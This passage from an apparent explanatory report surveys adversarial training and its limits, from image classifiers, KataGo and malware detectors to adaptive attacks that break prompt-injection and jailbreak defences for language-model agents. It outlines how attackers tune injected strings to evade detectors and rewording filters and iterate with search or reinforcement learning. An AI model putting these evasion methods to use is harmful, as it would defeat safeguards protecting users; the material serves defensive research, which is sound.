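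Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found out why. The loss on one-step examples can fall in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there no longer points towards a damaging change. Training rewards both equally because it measures only the loss on the examples the attack produces. When a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker but damaging changes still exist, researchers call this gradient masking.

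One of their tests took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, which raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Single-step attacks computed on other networks were also more effective, with error rates of about 36%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a result like this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

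Kurakin and colleagues had noticed another warning sign when they used the version of the one-step attack that starts from the correct label. The trained network was *more* accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They think the attack alters images in such a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to read the correct label from the alteration. They call this "label leaking" and recommend testing with attacks that do not use the correct label.

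To remedy gradient masking, Tramèr and colleagues also trained the network on adversarial examples made against other networks, whose weights stayed fixed. The network in training can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. This helped against attackers who also had to work from other networks. For one design, the highest error rate from any of the transferred attacks they tried fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. A network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had to submit their images without trying them on the target. But Tramèr and colleagues also reported that attackers who knew the weights did about as well as before if they took several steps, or a random step first.

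Mądry and colleagues instead trained with a stronger attack, and their networks gained real but far from complete resistance to PGD (the next section gives the measurements). For some years this seemed to show that one-step training was useless. Wong and colleagues then found that it could work on CIFAR-10 if the step began at a random point. They tested each network with 50 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, a much stronger attack than the one used in training. The limit ε was 8/255 throughout.

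| Start of the one-step attack in training | Step size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The networks that failed completely did as well as the others on clean images. Wong and colleagues suggest that these networks had trained on too narrow a range of changes. A full step from the original image changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε. An oversized step does the same after the projection cuts it back. The network never trains on smaller changes, so it learns to handle only the largest ones.

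This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, happens suddenly. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) tracked it over longer runs. Without a random start, accuracy under PGD began to collapse after about 30 passes through the training data, just as accuracy under the one-step attack rose sharply. With a random start, the same thing happened after about 180 passes, so the random start only delayed the failure in that experiment. Wong and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses.

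*FreeLB* (2019) cites work showing that networks trained against PGD with too few steps can also develop a badly distorted loss, and that stronger attacks then break them. Careful testers therefore use more attack steps and more random starts than the developer used in training.

### What each update costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. An attack with k steps adds about k of each, so training with seven-step PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), the CIFAR-10 training by Mądry and colleagues took about four days on one graphics processor, and others who tried similar training on ImageNet needed clusters larger than most organisations could afford.

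*Adversarial Training for Free!* avoids most of this extra computation by using each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the input, so it updates the model and the attack together. It trains on each batch m times in a row, which gives the attack m steps, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. The drawback is that the attack is always slightly out of date, because the weights change between attack steps. *Defense That Attacks* uses this variant.

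Wong and colleagues reported a much larger speedup. Their one-step method reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, while the original PGD training took 83 hours on their hardware. Most of the difference came from using a different network and general techniques for faster training. With the same changes, PGD training took 17 and a half minutes, so replacing seven steps with one made training a little under three times as fast.

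The model may also have to be larger, so every pass takes more computation. Mądry and colleagues found that small digit classifiers that could learn the ordinary task failed under PGD training, giving the same answer to every image. Separating every allowed alteration of a cat image from every allowed alteration of a dog image requires a more complicated boundary than separating the original images, and a network needs more capacity to learn it. For CIFAR-10, they made a standard network ten times wider.

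### Why text is harder

PGD works on images because a pixel value can change slightly and still be valid. Text consists of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a developer can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient usually produces a list that matches no token, and rounding it to the nearest token may restore the original.

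An attacker who can send only text has to choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, far too many to try. Nasr and colleagues describe methods that narrow the choice by using the gradient to propose replacement tokens, often for one position at a time. These methods then run the model on the candidates, keep the most promising ones and start again. Each round takes many runs of a large model, and the whole search would have to be repeated as the weights change. It is also hard to decide what S should contain. The number of changed tokens is a poor substitute for ε, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact.

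One way to avoid the search is to attack the embeddings instead of the tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes this approach, in which PGD alters the embeddings and the model learns to respond harmlessly despite the changes. This takes much less computation than searching for text, and researchers are still developing it as a defence against jailbreaks. For instance, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that gives more weight to the altered examples on which the model does worst.

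However, many altered embeddings don't correspond to any text an attacker could type. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that worked with an optimised embedding but consistently failed after conversion to real tokens, because the conversion moved the embedding further than the attack could tolerate. A developer who trains on such embeddings may be spending effort on impossible attacks and not covering the text that attackers can send.

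Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters for prompt injection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with six versions of the embedding attack. On a standard set of injected instructions, the attack success rate was between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on a fixed collection of text attacks. Because the embedding attacks had done worse than a method that involved no search, the researchers used text attacks for the rest of their experiments, including some they found by search during training. They tried only one model and one training procedure, and the result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

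## What does adversarial training protect against, and what does it leave open?

Adversarial training works best against the input changes that the developer's attack searches during training, though even there the protection is incomplete. It is often weak against other changes, and a real attacker has no reason to avoid those. Most measurements come from image classifiers, because pixel changes are easy to define and search, but researchers have also tested a Go program and malware detectors.

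### Accuracy on small photographs

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 labelled about 87% of clean test pictures correctly. An attacker who knew its weights and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 reduced this to 50.0% with seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% with twenty. An attacker who had to prepare the pictures on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%. Networks without adversarial training get almost every picture wrong when an attacker who knows their weights makes changes of this size, so accuracy near 50% was a large improvement, but it was still too low for uses such as self-driving cars.

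RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, again with a limit of 8/255, up from the previous record of 71.07%. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so the top score may have risen since. AutoAttack is a harder test than twenty steps of PGD, so the 28-point gain since 2017 probably understates the progress.

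Much of that progress came from more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers trained image generators on them and produced millions more. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues saw 500 million training examples, with seven generated pictures for every real one. To find out how far this could go, they trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results:

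L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here L is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain if both N and D were infinite. Higher-quality generated pictures lower both B and E, so a developer can't fully make up for poor pictures by generating more of them.

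According to the formula, when the pictures are good, the network and the data should grow at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the formula and trained a network of 79 million weights, using the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder with 267 million. The smaller network scored about one point higher under attack.

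The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of the time. To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures, out of 10,000, that the team's best network had misclassified. The researchers classed a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

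By this standard, 727 of the pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what a 32-pixel picture shows, at least when smaller changes no longer fool the network.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. That agreement may be partly luck, since it rests on three colleagues' judgements and an untested assumption. But people in the study could still recognise 1,902 of the pictures that fooled the network, so about 72% of its failures under attack were real mistakes. On valid pictures alone, the network scored 79.49%, against an estimated 96.46% for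 people.

### What the protection costs

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on clean inputs. The best CIFAR-10 network loses a modest amount of accuracy compared with ordinary training, which now gets nearly 100% of clean pictures right. The loss can be much larger on the more varied photographs of ImageNet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), ResNet-50, an older standard classifier, got 76.1% of clean pictures right after ordinary training and 54.5% after adversarial training with ε at 8/255. One reason may be that adversarial training makes a model, like the linear cat classifier, discard small differences between categories that help with clean pictures.

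Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and helps only when someone attacks. Under PGD with a limit of 4/255, the ordinary ResNet-50 got every picture wrong and the adversarially trained one got 38.9% right. If all errors count equally, the trained network makes fewer errors only when attackers have altered more than about 36% of the pictures. If an error caused by an attacker does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one picture in 180. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile therefore depends as much on the expected frequency and harm of attacks as on the network.

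Developers can adjust the balance. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss called TRADES, which has the form

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second term, f(x) is the model's answer and D measures how much the attack changes it. Increasing β makes the answers change less under attack but usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5. This β is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling formula.

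Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Their best network, which sorts tiny pictures into ten categories, took more than 10²¹ operations to train. By a standard rule of thumb, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, a general language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²², so the picture network needed at least a fortieth as much computation.

Adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked versions of its training pictures while getting worse on attacked pictures it has never seen. In catastrophic overfitting the network adapts to a weak attack, but robust overfitting can happen even when the attack is strong, because the network adapts too closely to the training pictures. Developers can save the version that does best on attacked pictures held back from training, or supply more data. In most of their scaling experiments,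 Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough pictures to show each one only once, but overfitting still set in sooner when the pictures were poor quality.

Adversarial training can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* used 36 trained models as stand-ins for an attacker's target and made altered images on each. Images made on adversarially trained models fooled other models significantly more often than images made on ordinary ones. This fits what the human labellers saw, since fooling a robust network requires changing something that people and other models also rely on. A company that publishes the weights of a robust classifier may therefore be helping attackers fool everyone else's models.

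### Kinds of change the model has not seen

Kaufmann and colleagues tested image classifiers against eight kinds of attack other than small, independent changes to pixel values. The attacks warped the picture, broke it into coarse blocks, or covered it with snowflakes, coloured polygons or wood-grain rings. Each attack used PGD to choose the details, such as the brightness of each snowflake, that would most mislead the classifier. A human study checked that people could still recognise the pictures.

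| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean pictures | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | Average over eight unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| Limit on the combined size of all changes | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |

Some protection carried over, but it was small and uneven. The network trained at 8/255 scored 23.9% under the wood-grain attack and 15.6% under snow, but only 0.7% under coloured polygons. Training with a limit on the combined size of the change did slightly better on average. This kind of limit lets an attacker alter some pixels a lot if others stay almost the same.

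A network can resist unseen changes better than this even if it has no defence against small pixel changes. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which was not adversarially trained, averaged 19.2% on the eight unseen kinds but scored 0.0% against pixel changes of 4/255. It is a newer and larger classifier trained on far more pictures, so the comparison is not like for like, and adversarially trained versions of newer designs scored higher still, at 22.3% and 25.8%. But the result does show that a leaderboard for small pixel changes can't replace a test of other attacks.

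Training harder against one kind of change can make a network weaker against other kinds. In an earlier version of the same work, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories with increasing limits on the change to each pixel value. A score of 100 means that a network is as accurate under an attack as the best networks trained against that attack. The last column gives the average score for six attacks that were not used in training.

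| Limit in training (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score against the trained attack | Average score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training helped against all the attacks up to a limit of about 4. Beyond 8, the score against unseen attacks fell while the score against the trained attack kept rising. A developer who tested only the trained attack would have picked the network with a limit of 16, which did worse on clean pictures and unseen attacks than the network with a limit of 4.

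Adding more attacks to the training has had mixed results. The best network that Kang and colleagues trained with a limit on the combined size of the change scored 50.7 against unseen attacks. Training against both kinds of pixel limit used twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. Another method uses less computation and trains on random mixtures of distorted copies of each picture, without any attacks. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

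Researchers still face this problem. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes trade-offs between resisting one kind of change to an input and resisting another, and notes that training against many kinds takes a lot of computation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) does not assume that the developer knows every attack in advance, and studies how to update a trained model when a new one appears. This is closer to how security companies already work, but it leaves a period when attackers know of the new attack and the model has not yet trained on it.

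Even within one kind of change, the ranking of defences depends on the size limit testers choose. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the limit grows. The curves for different networks can cross, so a network that is better at one limit may be worse at another. When they moved the limit away from RobustBench's standard value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking for changes of limited combined size. They also point out that available benchmarks do not cover sparse changes, which alter a few pixels by a large amount.

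### KataGo and the attackers that kept winning

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversarial program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It won 97% of games against KataGo's latest network but lost to amateur players.

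The attacker usually won with a trick researchers call the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human players can learn to spot the trick easily.

The rules of Go fix what an attacker may do, so S is in a sense known exactly. It contains every legal way to play, but it is far too large to search, and training covers only the strategies the program encounters. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) thought Go should still be an easy case because the program is already superhuman, an attacker has few options on each turn, and learning to beat a strange opponent need not make the program worse at ordinary play. They tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

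KataGo's developer had introduced one of these defences in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and he started a small share of those games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that contained the cyclic attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 network trained this way beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even when the network chose its moves without looking ahead.

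In another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. For their remaining defence, they tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the blind spot by replacing it with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

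New attackers beat all three. The table gives the attackers' win rates by the number of visits, a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more, though their transformer version needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players.

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
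|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Positions from both these attacks added, May 2024 network | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
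| Same network | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same project. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This was a new weakness, but most of the successful attackers used variations on the old one. They changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person. KataGo seems to have learned the particular rings it had seen rather than the general idea that a ring can be captured.

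The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The attacker trained separately against the nine-round network almost never won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, but that was still 1,401 days of processor time, which is too expensive for most hobbyists. However, a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand once a program had found them, so only the first attacker has to pay for that computation.

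Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might protect KataGo completely. Finding that variety takes much more computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. The researchers suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because training only against its own style of play gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. The latest network they tested was from May 2024, so the win rates do not describe later versions of KataGo.

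### Programs that must still run

Malware authors are real attackers with money at stake, and their files have to work. A detector usually converts a file into numerical features and then classifies those. The features might include how often a keyword occurs, how large each part of the file is and which system functions the program calls. PGD can easily find a change to the features that makes the detector call a malicious file harmless, but it may be impossible to write a file that has those features.

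Suppose the attack lowers the number of calls to some network function from 3 to 2.6. A program can't call a function 2.6 times, and rounding down to 2 might remove the call that sends out the stolen passwords. More generally, according to *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), there is no reliable way to turn a set of features back into a program, the altered program must still do its job, and any real change to it tends to alter other features too.

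A developer who runs adversarial training on features alone can therefore make S both too broad and too narrow. Some of the training then goes to files that cannot exist, much as training on altered embeddings may go to text that nobody can type. The training may also miss changes that attackers can make to real files, because padding a file with a large block of harmless content can move its features much further than a small ε allows.

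Attackers can avoid the difficulty by changing the file itself. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes a 2017 attack that used a list of edits known to leave a program working. Other attackers added an unused section to the file and wrote only there, a limit similar to the one in the PDF experiments. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) reports an automated method that took less than two minutes on average to turn a piece of malware into a variant that evaded a hardened classifier. Its makers had hardened the classifier by means other than adversarial training, so this result mainly shows how quickly attackers can produce such variants.

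Adversarial training has worked better on malware than other defences borrowed from image classification. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences, and adversarial training was the only borrowed defence that worked well. *How to Train your Antivirus* then adapted it to a commercial antivirus company's detector design, which examines reports of what a program does when it runs. Instead of projected gradient descent (PGD), the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program by trial and error. The attacking program tried sequences of changes that a working program could really make, and earned a reward when it fooled the detector. The researchers retrained the detector on the successful variants and repeated the process. After a few rounds, the attack success rate fell to 0%.

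Every example in that training was something a malware author could build, so the result is more convincing than the same figure for altered features. But it applies only to the changes on the attacking program's list. KataGo also learned to beat nearly every attacker it trained against, then lost to new ones. A malware author who thinks of an edit not on the list is in the same position as those new attackers.

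*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found a more typical gain for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. It retrained several detectors on altered traffic and added a separate label for that traffic, alongside "normal" and "attack". The average attack success rate fell from 56% to 25%. The gain depended on the type of attack and on the altered samples used in training.

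### Proofs that hold within S

All the scores so far come from attacks that someone tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change in S can alter the model's answer for a given input. The margin rule for the linear cat classifier was one such proof. For neural networks, researchers have to use a cautious estimate or change how the model makes its decision.

One method assumes that each pixel value can lie anywhere within ε of the original and calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network's first layer could take. It then does the same for each later layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the picture is certified. But the calculation treats every number as if it could reach its worst value independently of the others, so the ranges grow too wide from layer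 to layer. In a deep network, many safe pictures therefore fail the test.

Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each one and takes the most common label. A small change to the original barely affects the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, then no change of length less than

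R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ at 0.5 and p at 99%, R is about 1.16. The developer can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

This is not enough to cover the usual CIFAR-10 test. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. Certifying that length with the same noise would require the winning label to have a probability of about 99.97%, on pictures so noisy that even a person might struggle to label them. More noise would increase R for a given p but make it harder to keep p high. The classifier also has to run on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies to label a single picture.

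A certificate holds even against attackers who know everything about the defence and have unlimited tries, but it covers only S, the set of input changes specified in the proof. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* cites a method that combines proofs for two kinds of pixel limit into one proof for a whole family of them. That family still excludes coloured polygons, and a proof about pixel values doesn't protect a Go program against a new way of playing.

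A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. It can even be harmful if S is too large. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the attack had changed what some pictures actually showed, and a classifier with a certificate at 8/255 would have to keep giving them the old label.

RobustBench accepts certified models but mostly ranks networks by measured accuracy. Its maintainers say it is often unclear which defences make a model more robust and which only stop particular attacks from working. A measured score can therefore fall when someone finds a stronger attack, and the maintainers invite researchers to submit such attacks.

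## Why do defences fail against attackers who adapt?

Developers have to finish a defence before anyone can attack it. Once they release it, it stays the same until the next update, while attackers can study it and adjust their attacks after each attempt. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

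Attackers can adapt to a defence and try many times. A static test removes both advantages, because its attacks come from a fixed list that existed before the defence, and each case usually gets a single try. Many defences have done well on such tests and then failed almost completely against people or programs that adapted.

### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

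1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. A defence that let through only 0.1% of attacks would look excellent in most papers, but an attacker with 800 tries would still have a 55% chance of getting past it. To keep that attacker's chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 15,600.

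Ordinary tests cannot measure rates that low. A developer who runs 1,000 attacks and sees none succeed can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the attacker with 800 tries would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. Suppose a defence stops every attack on 99 users out of 100 and none on the last one. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack on the other 99 users achieves nothing. Learning from failures helps the attacker. If the attacker learned enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance of success, starting from 1%, they would have a 72% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 14% without learning.

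In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much it matters that attackers can learn from earlier attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model does a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets or recommending whether to accept a research paper, and another attacks it by writing part of what it reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it sees the defender's reply and learns whether the attack worked. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, as an email assistant might when it opens a new message. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, played both roles in 945 contests.

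In the first round, the attackers succeeded in at most 1% of contests against any of the three models. After 15 rounds, their success rates had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and were still rising. The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

This rise does not prove that the attackers learned, since a constant 1% chance of success per round would produce 14% after 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36, although they also had 15 tries. The samples are small, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired. Even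 so, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

A defender can benefit from memory too. In another comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started afresh each time and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the conversation. Memory helps only if the attacker has to stay in one conversation, because someone who sends separate emails or opens a new session after each failure can avoid it.

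### Defences that hid their gradients

Image researchers were the first to learn about adaptive attackers, working with classifiers that are now obsolete. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to resist attackers who knew everything about the network, but none had a formal proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Some part of the design destroyed or scrambled the gradient, so standard attacks could not find the damaging changes, even though those changes still existed. This is also gradient masking, but it comes from the design rather than from what the network learns in training. Under each paper's own threat model, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

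One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills with ones as the value rises, like the column in a thermometer. On a scale with ten steps, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually does not change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to choose which changes to make.

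Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the real encoding forwards to get the network's answer, then replacing each sudden step with a smooth ramp when they worked backwards to find the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it repeatedly leads to damaging changes. The defence's developers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with each pixel value changed by up to about 8/255. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 0%.

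Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack that covered many of the possible random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that did not obscure gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and both performed about as well as reported. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other method trained a network partly on one-step attacks and partly on adversarial examples made in advance for an earlier network. It kept 15% accuracy, close to the reported 16%, against changes about half as large. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70% against changes of that size.

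Training explains most of this difference. Mądry and colleagues trained their network against a strong, continually updated attack with usable gradients, so it had to become harder to fool. They also ran every check for hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

Adversarial training fails if another defence weakens the attack used in training. The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, using an attack adapted to the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had been trained on weak examples and learned to resist only those. The original paper's results should have raised suspicion, because images prepared on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the developers' own attack had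 managed with full knowledge of the target.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Developers responded to these results by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all with an adaptive test in the original paper. They got past every one and found that most added no robustness.

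Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had built elaborate attacks that were hard to optimise, or had maximised a quantity that could rise without the network making more mistakes. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers. Often only one or two parts of a complicated defence mattered, and an attack could target those alone. Several developers had also added adversarial training to their method, and their networks were less robust than adversarial training alone would have made them, for the same reason as with thermometer encoding.

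No single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That was true with the tools of the time, but language models can now read a description of a defence and propose attacks on it, so people no longer have to tailor every part of an attack themselves.

### Eight defences for agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against adaptive attacks on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each of 100 test cases, a tool returned text containing an injected instruction. The attacker added a string of tokens to the injection, using a gradient-guided search to find the tokens that made the agent most likely to begin its reply by calling the attacker's tool.

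Zhan and colleagues then changed the search to suit each defence. Against a detector, which is a second model that looks for injections, they minimised a combined loss,

α · L(attack) + (1 − α) · L(detect),

where the first term is low when the agent obeys, the second is low when the detector sees nothing wrong, and α sets the balance. A detector trained for this purpose had flagged 61% of the plain injections. It flagged 1% of the new ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Another defence reworded incoming text to break up such strings. With a string made for an undefended agent, the attack success rate against the Llama agent was 8%. It rose to 54% with a string designed to survive rewording.

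One of the eight defences, adversarial fine-tuning, trained the agent further on examples in which it had resisted an injection. This had cut the attack success rate on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. Once attackers adapted, their success rate was above 50% against all eight defences. A string made for a particular defence usually worked best against that defence, so the attacks were exploiting specific weaknesses rather than just being stronger in general.

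These results also weaken Chen and colleagues' argument that a simple filter can catch the unreadable strings that gradient-based attacks produce. Zhan and colleagues tested a filter that caught 65% of those strings. When they switched to a search that builds readable strings from left to right, the filter caught 1%. The attack success rate was then 76% on the Vicuna agent and 61% on the Llama agent.

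The attackers in this study could see the weights of both the agent and the detector, which is rarely possible with a commercial system. The models were small, and Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone, although developers often combine several.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the broadest test so far. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released it in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published or commercial defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The tests included large commercial models and did not usually need access to their weights. Most of the original evaluations of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

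Their four families of attack all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, and uses the best to write the next ones.

- Gradient-based attacks played only a small part. Nasr and colleagues used them on one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model without safety training writes the attack, sees the reply and a score, and revises its text over five tries. It had 32 such sessions for each case, and training adjusted its weights towards whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the methods section of the paper on the defence.
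- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising injections after seeing how the target responded to them. A separate model rates each result from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 tries.
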